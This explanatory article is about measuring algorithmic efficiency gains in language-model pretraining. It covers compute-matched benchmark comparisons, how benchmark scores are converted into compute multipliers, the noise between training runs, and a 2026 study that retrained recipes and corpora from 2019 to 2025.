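# Estimating algorithmic efficiency gains in language-model pretraining from benchmark comparisons at matched compute

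## What an efficiency gain means and how it is expressed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The amount needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen over the years because researchers keep finding better network designs, training procedures and training text. An efficiency gain is the factor by which that amount falls. If a new way of building models performs as well as an old one with a quarter of the arithmetic, the gain is 4×.

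Forecasts of AI progress depend on the yearly efficiency gain, which is poorly known. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, collects the published estimates for pretraining, the main stage of training. Their error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The range is wide partly because data are limited and partly because people use the same name for different measurements.

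### Training compute and loss

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus. Post-training then shapes the model for use, through methods such as fine-tuning on smaller, selected datasets and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

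Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers rarely count them one by one. Most use an estimate from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, or weights) and D is the number of training tokens. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, explains where the 6 comes from. When the network processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2N operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the weights. At each layer, it calculates how the error changes with the weights and how the error changes with the layer's inputs. Each of these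 two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add about 4N, for a total of about 6N per token.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3.2e23 FLOP. The same calculation gives 5.0e23 FLOP for DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. The paper's own figure for Gopher is 5.76e23, about 14% higher. An error of that size hardly matters when distinguishing a 3× gain from a 30× gain.

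The choice of which parameters to count in N can matter more in small experiments. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that both conventions use the same formula. In a huge model, the table holds a negligible share of the parameters. In a six-layer network that is 256 numbers wide, with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table has about 13 million parameters and the layers together have fewer than 5 million. The estimate also omits part of the compute used by attention, the operation by which the network relates each token to earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text the model processes at once.

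Researchers usually measure performance in pretraining by loss, the model's average error in predicting held-out text (text not used in its training). Loss is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 20 tokens, and a loss of 2.7 is a perplexity of about 15.

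Loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, so two models' losses are comparable only on the same text, tokenized the same way. Even then, a model whose training data resemble the test text has an advantage. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), who trained models on corpora from different years in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared them by benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The same gain in points can mean a larger improvement at some scores than at others. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, remark that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first divides the number of errors by about 500, while the second reduces it by slightly less than half. Expressing such differences in terms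 of compute gives them a common unit.

A scaling curve links the two quantities. It is the fitted relation between a recipe's training compute and its loss or benchmark score. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of their models fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. Hoffmann and colleagues added a floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have because text is never completely predictable.

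With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Compute-optimal training uses the combination of model size and token count that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find this combination and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Their result became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

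### The definition and its two readings

A recipe is everything that defines a training run apart from its compute budget: the architecture (the design of the network), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the settings and, unless a study holds them fixed, the data. Let A be an older recipe, the reference, and B a newer one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain of B over A as a function f such that

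B trained with C / f(C) FLOP performs as well as A trained with C FLOP.

The value of the compute-equivalent gain function f at a particular compute budget is called a multiplier. Most earlier work treated the gain as one number that holds at every budget. If the gain varies with the budget, a multiplier applies only at the budget where it was measured.

When performance is plotted against training compute, each recipe has a scaling curve, and recipe B's curve lies above and to the left of recipe A's. The efficiency gain is the horizontal gap between the curves, which is the compute saved by using B to reach a fixed level of performance. The vertical gap is the improvement in performance at a fixed compute budget. A compute-matched comparison trains both recipes with the same compute, so it measures the vertical gap.

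DeepMind's Chinchilla is a real example of one change in training that has been measured both ways. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with Gopher's compute budget but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens. In the vertical reading, it scored more than seven points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the horizontal reading, using fitted loss curves to calculate that the new split between parameters and tokens cut the compute needed for a given loss by 2× to 4× in the largest models of the time. Converting the MMLU gain into a compute saving requires a scaling curve.

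Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, spell out the conversion for improvements made after pretraining, though the steps suit any improvement:

1. Train without the improvement, using compute C, and record the performance.
2. Train with it, again using C, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old recipe would have matched that better performance.
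4. The gain is C′ / C.

In Gundlach and colleagues' notation, this number is f(C′), the gain at the larger budget. It equals f(C) only if the gain is constant between the two budgets. Step 3 is usually the least reliable, because nobody has trained the old recipe at C′ and the estimate depends on extrapolating its curve. Sometimes the old recipe levels off below the new recipe's score. No amount of compute then closes the gap, so C′ does not exist and the gain is undefined.

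Davidson and colleagues also require compute-optimal training for both the old and new recipes. Otherwise, an inefficient run of the old recipe makes the gain look larger than it is. Developers of commercial models often deliberately depart from compute-optimal training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. Such a model uses more training compute than its recipe needed to reach the same performance.

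### Rates and effective compute

Suppose, with invented numbers, that recipe A needs 1e21 FLOP to score 60 on a test, and that recipe B, which appears two years later, needs 2.5e20. The efficiency gain is 1e21 / 2.5e20, or 4×. If the gain is the same at every budget, B trained with 1e21 FLOP will score the same as A would with 4e21, say 66.

A gain of 4× in two years is 2× a year, because the yearly factors multiply. The compute needed for a score of 60 therefore halves every 12 months, which is its halving time. In general, a gain of G over t years is an annual factor of G^(1/t), and the halving time in months is 12 / log₂(annual factor).

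| Annual factor | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months |
| 2× | 12 months |
| 3× | 7.6 months |
| 4× | 6 months |
| 10× | 3.6 months |

When the compute requirement halves, a fixed amount of compute can do twice as much work, so many authors quote the halving time as a doubling time. An annual rate calculated from two recipes spreads the gain evenly over the years between them, even if all of it came in one month.

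Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference recipe. In the example, a run of B with 1e21 FLOP has an effective compute equivalent to 4e21 FLOP with recipe A. In 2020, OpenAI compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a unit of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate, which they described as speculative. They multiplied the 300,000× growth in compute for the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25× improvement in efficiency, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. The 25× figure came from image classifiers, while the largest runs of 2018 were for systems such as game players, so the estimate assumes that progress in one field carried over to another. Any figure for effective compute also needs to be reported with its reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues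 show that the same series of models can show rapid efficiency growth against an old reference and none against a newer one.

### What "algorithmic progress" includes

Most researchers call the growth of efficiency over time "algorithmic progress", but what the term covers varies between studies. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on one dataset with one tokenizer, so "algorithm" in their experiments covers the architecture, the optimizer, the training settings and the split between parameters and tokens. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published results and could not separate better data from better use of data, and they warn that their estimate includes both. Epoch AI counts algorithms and data together as "software progress" and considers "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

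Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, objects more strongly in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge argues that calling everything left over after compute "algorithmic" misleads people about what has driven progress in the field, and that data should be a separate third term. The main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3, which have nearly the same architecture and training setup. Qwen3 performs vastly better, and Millidge credits its training data, which is much closer to the tasks people test. Millidge acknowledges having no measurements to support the argument, but proposes testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data at equal compute. Patel and Han later ran an experiment of this kind. Unless a study held the data fixed, "efficiency gain" is the safer term because it covers better data as well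 as better algorithms.

Estimates can also cover different stages of a model's life. Ho and colleagues exclude post-training, while Davidson and colleagues measured only post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known figures, equivalent to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that they agree by coincidence. Two of them concern the compute needed to train a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one.

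Counting in FLOP also leaves out many useful improvements. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention on graphics chips, saves time and energy without changing the operation count. It therefore doesn't count as an efficiency gain. Hernandez and Brown give an example in which dollar cost fell much further than FLOP. They found that the training FLOP needed to reach one standard of image recognition fell 10× over about four years. Entrants in a public contest called DawnBench cut the dollar cost of reaching the same standard by 184×, from $2,323 to $12.60, partly through cheaper hardware and fuller use of it.

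### Origins in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, brought this way of measuring progress to neural networks. Their fixed standard was the accuracy of AlexNet (2012), whose five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They retrained later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each had used when it first matched that accuracy. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3× less than AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet (2018) 25× less and EfficientNet (2019) 44× less. Over those seven years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

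Hernandez and Brown measured catch-up progress, the decline in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. This leaves out the advance AlexNet made in 2012, which they thought might well be larger than everything they could measure. The 44× gain was also sensitive to small choices. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. A smoother schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by 2× to 4× with no meaningful effect on their final accuracy. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a later study of about a hundred image models, used a statistical fit instead of retraining and estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months rather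 than every 16.

Language models have no single agreed task that has stayed informative for as long as ImageNet, the image-recognition task on which AlexNet was tested. Hernandez and Brown noted that machines took seven years to reach human level on ImageNet but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests. Collections of text such as Penn Treebank have served for longer as tests of prediction, but researchers have prepared the text and cut it into tokens in different ways over the years, which makes old and new results harder to compare. The evidence on language models therefore comes from several kinds of study: retraining old recipes and datasets at equal compute, changing one component at a time, comparing scaling curves across budgets, fitting regressions to published losses, comparing the benchmark scores of released models, and analysing the loss records that AI companies publish.

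## Turning a benchmark score into a compute multiplier

A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the whole passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens fixes this, because the resulting measure, bits per byte, doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Converting a benchmark score into different units cannot remove the advantage of a model whose training data resemble the test text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that the choice of text used to measure loss can decide which training recipe looks better. They plotted benchmark scores against loss for existing models trained on two public corpora, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama gave the better score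 at a given loss when loss was measured on C4 text, but C4 did when loss was measured on source code in 100 programming languages. This is probably because RedPajama includes a lot of code and C4 very little, so training on RedPajama lowers the loss on code without making a model better at conversation.

Researchers who compare datasets therefore often use benchmarks. A benchmark also favors corpora that contain more of the material it covers, but it at least tests something developers want a model to do.

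### OLMES

Many well-known benchmarks are too hard for the small models that researchers can afford to train repeatedly. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) set out a standard way to run ten easier multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the score from random guessing on each benchmark, along with the scores of the weakest and strongest of the 15 models they tested.

| Test | What it asks | Guessing | Pythia-1B | Llama 3 70B |
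|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 25 | 31.4 | 93.7 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | 25 | 63.4 | 97.7 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 50 | 56.8 | 91.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 20 | 50.9 | 83.2 |
| HellaSwag | The most sensible continuation of a text | 25 | 48.0 | 89.5 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 25 | 31.1 | 79.8 |
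| OpenBookQA | Elementary science facts | 25 | 40.4 | 93.4 |
| PIQA | How to do physical tasks | 50 | 68.9 | 91.6 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 33 | 46.4 | 78.9 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two words fits a blank | 50 | 52.7 | 84.1 |
| Average | | 33 | 49.0 | 88.4 |

The OLMES standard fixes the wording of each question, the five worked examples that precede it and the scoring rule. Such details can change scores substantially. Published scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge include both 60.2 and 78.6, mainly because the question formats differ. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the answers with letters, and the model has to pick a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation. Weak models score near chance in the multiple-choice format even when they have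 learned something about the subject, while strong models do much better in it. OLMES runs both formats and keeps the higher score.

### From points to compute

Davidson and colleagues convert a lead into a gain, C′ / C, where C is the compute used to train the new recipe and C′ is the compute at which the old recipe would match it. With benchmark scores, researchers can estimate C′ from a fitted line. They train the old recipe at several compute budgets and fit a straight line to its scores against the logarithm of compute. The slope is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. They then train the new recipe with compute C and find C′, the compute at which the line reaches the new recipe's score.

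If the reference line is S = a + b × log₁₀(C), then moving along it from C to C′ adds b × log₁₀(C′ / C) points. Setting this equal to the new recipe's lead gives

gain = 10^(score difference / points per tenfold compute)

In a hypothetical example, the new recipe scores 46, the reference scores 40, and the reference gains 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. The 6-point lead then corresponds to a compute multiplier of 10^(6/5), or about 16×. The multiplier would be 10× if the reference gained 6 points per tenfold increase, and about 32× if it gained 4.

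Because the lead is in the exponent, small errors in score become large errors in the compute multiplier. At a slope of 5, a one-point error in the lead changes the estimated gain by a factor of 10^(1/5), about 1.6, however large the gain is. Errors in the slope matter more when the lead is large. Changing the slope from 6 to 4 raises the estimated gain from 2.2× to 3.2× for a 2-point lead, but from 10× to 32× for a 6-point lead. If the lead and the slope each have an independent standard error of one point, the 16× gain in the example has a one-standard-error range of roughly 8× to 32×.

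Annual rates hide much of this error. If the two recipes are six years apart, gains of 10×, 16× and 32× come to 1.47×, 1.59× and 1.78× a year. Over a single year, the annual rate is the same as the total gain, so it includes the full error.

The conversion can also run in the opposite direction. A researcher trains the new recipe at several compute budgets and finds the smallest one at which it matches a given score of the reference recipe. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* calculates its multipliers this way. This avoids extrapolating the reference recipe's curve, but the new recipe's smallest runs may score too close to chance to be informative.

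### Floors, ceilings and curves

Accuracy can follow a straight line only over part of its range, since it starts at the guessing rate and can't exceed 100%. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and found S-shaped curves on benchmarks such as ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. They first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They then fit

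−log(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the rescaled accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If a reference recipe follows this curve and scores Q₁ at some budget, and the new recipe scores Q₂ at the same budget, the gain is (log Q₁ / log Q₂)^(1/α).

With an invented α of 0.06, a lead of 46% over 40% on the rescaled measure corresponds to a compute multiplier of 16×, as in the straight-line example. A lead of 86% over 80% on the same curve corresponds to nearly 700×. Using the slope from the middle of the curve to convert a lead near the top would therefore greatly underestimate the gain.

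Near the floor, the slope is close to zero, and dividing by it can produce almost any multiplier. Krajewski and colleagues exclude runs that score within five points of guessing, because those scores vary too much. On some tests this rule would remove nearly every run. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) examines GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written-out answers. The models in its main series scored close to zero until training compute reached 1e22 FLOP, and the 1e23 FLOP model then scored 25.9%. A standard fit to the models up to 1e20 FLOP predicted that score 13 points too low, and adding models up to 1e22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

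If the reference curve underestimates the old recipe's scores, the old recipe appears to need more compute than it does to match the new one, which inflates the estimated efficiency gain. The risk is greatest when the new recipe scores higher than any reference run.

A benchmark's format can cap scores below 100%. Llama 3 70B scores 93.7% on ARC-Challenge in the multiple-choice format but only 69.0% in the cloze format, where the scores of strong models flatten out. Using the higher of the two scores raises the ceiling but can put a jump in the curve. Gu and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter Ai2 model learned to handle multiple-choice MMLU questions only after about 400 billion tokens of training. If a model trained with the new recipe has passed that point and the reference model hasn't, part of the new recipe's lead comes from its model having learned the format. Wrong answer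 keys lower the ceiling further, and Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their curve that levels off below a perfect score.

### Noise between runs

Training the same recipe twice gives different scores because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. The most extensive evidence on this comes from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), an Ai2 experiment that trained 1,050 models, with three random seeds for each combination of 25 datasets and 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For some datasets, the standard deviation between seeds among the largest models reached 2 percentage points on most of the ten OLMES tests. If scores rise 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a 2-point error changes the estimated compute multiplier by a factor of 2.5.

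Averages over many tests vary less between training runs than scores on single tests. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training on three separate sets of data. The ten-test average was 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7, while the CommonsenseQA score ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Repeating only the last tenth probably understates the variation between full training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter baseline with three seeds and got averages of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on its own set of tests. If the average rises 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a half-point difference corresponds to a compute factor of about 1.26. An error of that size is tolerable when estimating a 16× gain, but it could account for all of a 1.2× gain.

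*Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds. It found large differences in benchmark accuracy, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. HellaSwag accuracy was relatively stable.

More seeds reduce random error, but they can't correct a badly chosen setting. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) trained GPT-2 Small (about 124 million parameters) on several versions of one dataset. Small changes in the learning rate within a nearly optimal range could reverse the ranking of those versions. In an efficiency comparison, a learning rate that suits the new recipe better than it suits the old one shows up as a gain.

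### The choice of tests

Two models can have nearly the same average but very different strengths. In Gu and colleagues' results, Ai2's OLMo-7B averages 65.3 and the smaller StableLM2-1.6B averages 65.1, but OLMo-7B leads by 7.8 points on HellaSwag and trails by 7.8 on Social IQa. A multiplier calculated from either test alone would put the model that leads on it far ahead. Part of the Social IQa gap may come from the format, since StableLM2's score is from the multiple-choice version and OLMo-7B's is from the cloze version. The datasets that do well on coding tests would probably differ from those that do well on OLMES, and some developers choose training data with particular benchmarks in mind.

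The target score matters too, because the curves of two recipes are rarely parallel. One recipe may need a third of the other's compute to reach a score of 45 but half of it to reach 55. The curves can also cross, so that the recipe that is better at one budget is worse at another. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves for different datasets cross, though they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

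### How reliably small runs rank recipes

Ranking two recipes is easier than measuring the gap between them, so the accuracy of small-scale rankings sets an upper limit on how far anyone can trust small-scale multipliers. Magnusson and colleagues treated the results of 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over three seeds, as the truth. They then measured decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs for which smaller models' results gave the same winner. Guessing would give 50%. Models with 150 million parameters, trained with about a fiftieth of the compute, reached about 80% on the OLMES average. Twenty-five datasets make 300 pairs, so about 60 pairs were ranked wrongly.

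ARC-Easy gave useful rankings with 1/100,000 of the compute used for the full-size runs. HellaSwag needed far more compute than ARC-Easy, and BoolQ's rankings were barely better than chance at any size below the target.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to several small models and extrapolating it to the full size. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at a single small size. Their standard method first predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, and its predictions for the 1-billion-parameter models were off by 3.1 points on average. If accuracy rises 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, an error of that size changes the compute multiplier by a factor of about 4. A curve can therefore rank most recipes correctly and still give inaccurate multipliers.

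Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, another Ai2 study, asked why some benchmarks rank recipes so much better than others. They define two quantities:

- Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few saved versions, divided by its average score.

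They measure noise this way because it needs no extra training. One 1-billion-parameter model's ARC-Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. When they trained 20 models with different seeds and data orders, the benchmarks whose scores varied most within a run also varied most between runs.

The ratio of the two quantities predicted decision accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither quantity did by itself. At small scale, HellaSwag has little noise but its scores lie close together, while ARC-Challenge spreads the models out but is noisy. More questions didn't always help. A set of about 30,000 machine-written questions was noisier than 300 questions from ARC-Easy, and the 16 best of MMLU's 57 subjects ranked datasets better than the full test.

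The ratio also shows when a benchmark is becoming less able to distinguish between models. HellaSwag's signal was 40 times its noise among models trained with about 2e22 FLOP, but only 8 times at 1.2e24 FLOP, mostly because the scores had bunched together. Social IQa's ratio fell from 8.7 to 2.0. The ratio for a 500-question mathematics test rose from 0.9 at 2e22 FLOP to 4.5 at 1.6e23 FLOP, as the models became good enough to solve some of it. No single benchmark is therefore likely to work across the whole range of compute budgets that a long-run efficiency estimate has to cover.

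Lourie, Hu and Cho are more pessimistic. They re-examined an earlier study that had fitted simple curves from loss to accuracy, and found that accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of its 46 tests (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, scattered widely or stayed flat before a sudden rise. The same test could also behave differently between studies. CommonsenseQA gave a clean trend in the DataDecide models and an erratic one in the earlier study, which used different software and fewer answer choices.

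Krajewski and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They fitted their curve to runs of up to 6e21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks but was 5.6 points on GSM8K. They also found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than predicting it in two steps, through loss. Magnusson and colleagues had found that the two-step method worked better, with a relative error of 6.5% compared with about 43% for one direct fit.

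Differences in method probably explain much of this disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues estimate two constants per benchmark, correct for guessing and discard runs near the floor, whereas the direct fits in DataDecide used S-curves with more constants and drew on much smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho count a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise as irregular, although an S-curve can fit that pattern once some of the rise is visible. They also included many tests that a researcher measuring efficiency would avoid. The safest reading is that the conversion can work on well-chosen tests, within or slightly beyond the range of the training runs, but that each study has to show that it does.

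### Smoother measures

Accuracy discards information about the probabilities a model assigns to answers. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20% but still assigns 30% to a wrong one, its accuracy on that question remains zero even though it has improved. Researchers can instead record the probability of the right answer, usually adjusted for its length, or calculate bits per byte on the text of that answer. Both measures can improve long before accuracy does.

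The effect is largest on tests that small models can't pass. Magnusson and colleagues found that accuracy on two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, was almost useless for predicting which dataset would win at full size. The probability of the correct answer predicted the winner about 80% of the time. Heineman and colleagues found that switching to bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio on MBPP from 2.0 to 41.8. On the average of their 30 benchmarks, it raised decision accuracy from 77% to 84%.

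Some of that improvement comes from changing what is being predicted. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and large models, so when they use bits per byte for the small models, they also predict bits per byte for the large ones. Switching to bits per byte raised their decision accuracy from 51% to 90% on Minerva MATH, a mathematics test. Magnusson and colleagues kept the large models' accuracy as the target, and using probability for the small models barely helped on mathematics. When they changed the target to probability as well, decision accuracy rose above 80%.

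Probability measures also share part of the problem with loss. A dataset full of science articles makes scientific wording more probable, in wrong answers as well as right ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that, at small scale, the total probability of all the answers predicted winners about as well as the probability of the right answer. They suggest this total may reflect how much text from the subject a model has seen. Within about a factor of ten of full-size compute, accuracy tended to predict winners better than either measure. An efficiency gain measured in bits per byte may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the test's style, and may not equal the gain in correct answers.

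Ai2's later model report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a compromise in which developers use smoother measures for small experiments (up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens) and enlarge or drop the noisiest tests.

Van Adrichem and colleagues keep accuracy as the metric but make the questions easier. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and vary the amount of help. Accuracy rises smoothly with help, even in models that score zero without it. They then fit one curve to both compute and help, and use it to predict accuracy without help. Fitted only to models of up to 1e20 FLOP, the curve came within 3 points of the 1e23 FLOP model's GSM8K score, which the standard fit had missed by 13 points. The method needs worked solutions or a stronger model, and the published tests are forecasts within families of similar models,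 so its accuracy for comparing old and new recipes is still unknown.

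## Retraining past recipes and datasets at equal compute

The most direct way to compare old and new recipes is to retrain both under the same conditions. Patel and Han did this in September 2026, in a larger version of the experiment Millidge proposed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and published the results on the website of Patel's podcast, the Dwarkesh Podcast. At their largest compute budget, newer data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by 12.0×, while newer model designs and training methods cut it by 3.7×.

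### Seven years of models and data

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one public corpus and one openly published model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimizer and training settings without the data. The model recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and include GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX. Over that period, developers changed how networks represent word order, the method for setting starting weights, the learning-rate schedule, and where the network rescales its internal values to keep training stable.

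The corpora range from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Ultra-FineWeb starts from scrapes of the whole web and keeps the pages that a trained classifier rates highly.

The five compute budgets were 1e17, 3.16e17, 1e18, 3.16e18 and 1e19 FLOP. At each budget, Patel and Han tried different model sizes and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the training corpus. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest budget is enough to train a model with about 29 million parameters, and the largest is enough to train one with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Training GPT-3 took some 32,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs.

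All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer, processed up to 2,048 tokens at a time and were trained in batches of 262,144 tokens. Patel and Han tuned the learning rate by testing a range of values at five combinations of model size and token count and fitting a formula to the best values. For OLMo 2, they used the settings that Ai2 had published for small models. They scored the models on OLMES, the set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. The scaling curves use at least three random seeds per point. A separate grid of all 49 combinations of model recipe and corpus, at 3.16e18 FLOP, uses one seed per combination.

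A gain of 12× at 1e19 FLOP means that the newer corpus matched the reference's score with about 8.3e17 FLOP. That amount lies between two of the budgets, so the 12× figure depends on interpolation. If noise makes a curve cross the target score more than once, Patel and Han use the earliest crossing, which favors the newer recipe.

| Change, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year (one standard deviation) | Halving time |
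|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19–1.29) | 39 months |
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45–1.57) | 20 months |
| Both, by multiplying the two gains | 44× | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Both, measured together | 15× | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) | 18 months |

### Combining the two gains

Patel and Han describe improvements from model recipes and corpora as mostly independent. They modeled each of the 49 scores in the grid as the sum of an average, a recipe effect and a corpus effect. This model explained 88% of the variance.

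Effects that add in score multiply in compute, provided that score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Suppose the reference gains b points per tenfold increase in compute, the new model recipe adds m points at every budget and the new data add d points. The separate gains are 10^(m/b) and 10^(d/b), and the gain from making both changes is

10^((m + d)/b) = 10^(m/b) × 10^(d/b)

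If scores rise 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a 12.0× gain corresponds to a lead of 5.4 points and a 3.7× gain to 2.8 points. The combined lead of 8.2 points corresponds to a 44× gain, or 1.9× a year over six years.

Data account for about two thirds of the combined 44× gain on a logarithmic scale, since the logarithm of 12.0 is about 66% of the logarithm of 44. The study's headline is that data contributed 3.24 times as much as model changes, which is the 12.0× gain from data divided by the 3.7× gain from model changes. That ratio is a poor measure of the split because it grows with time even if both kinds of progress continue at the same pace. After another six years, the gains would be 144× and 13.7× and the ratio would be 10.5, but data's share of the logarithm would still be about 66%.

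However, the 44× figure is calculated, and the direct measurement was much lower. Patel and Han compared the 2019 model recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 model recipe on 2025 data and found a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Random error probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the gap between 44× and 15× would be more than two standard errors wide if the three estimates had independent errors of the size reported.

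The two improvements may overlap, so that a better model recipe helps less once the data are good. Or the gains may shrink at small budgets, which matters here because a 44× gain would require the 2025 combination to match the 2019 one with only 2.3e17 FLOP. The 88% figure is compatible with either explanation because it describes the whole grid. The unexplained 12% of the variance leaves a typical error about a third as large as the spread in scores, so there could still be a sizeable shortfall in the one corner where both changes are greatest.

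The shortfall also makes data's two-thirds share less certain, because the share depends on which change comes first. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, changing the data first gives 12× and the new model recipe then adds only 1.25×, so data account for about 92% of the logarithmic gain. Changing the model recipe first gives 3.7× and the new data then add about 4×, which lowers data's share to 52%, still slightly more than half. The measured 15× is a better estimate of the total gain than the product of the separate gains.

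### One recipe and one corpus a year

The results depend on which recipe and corpus represent each year, as Patel and Han acknowledge. GPT-NeoX did better than the older GPT-2 at the four smaller budgets but worse at 1e19 FLOP. Patel and Han suspect benchmark noise, since GPT-NeoX had the lower loss on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. It combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, and most of that material probably does little to help on a test written in ordinary English. Starting with the Pile would have produced a data gain larger than 12×. The multipliers for both GPT-NeoX and the Pile come from extrapolated curves.

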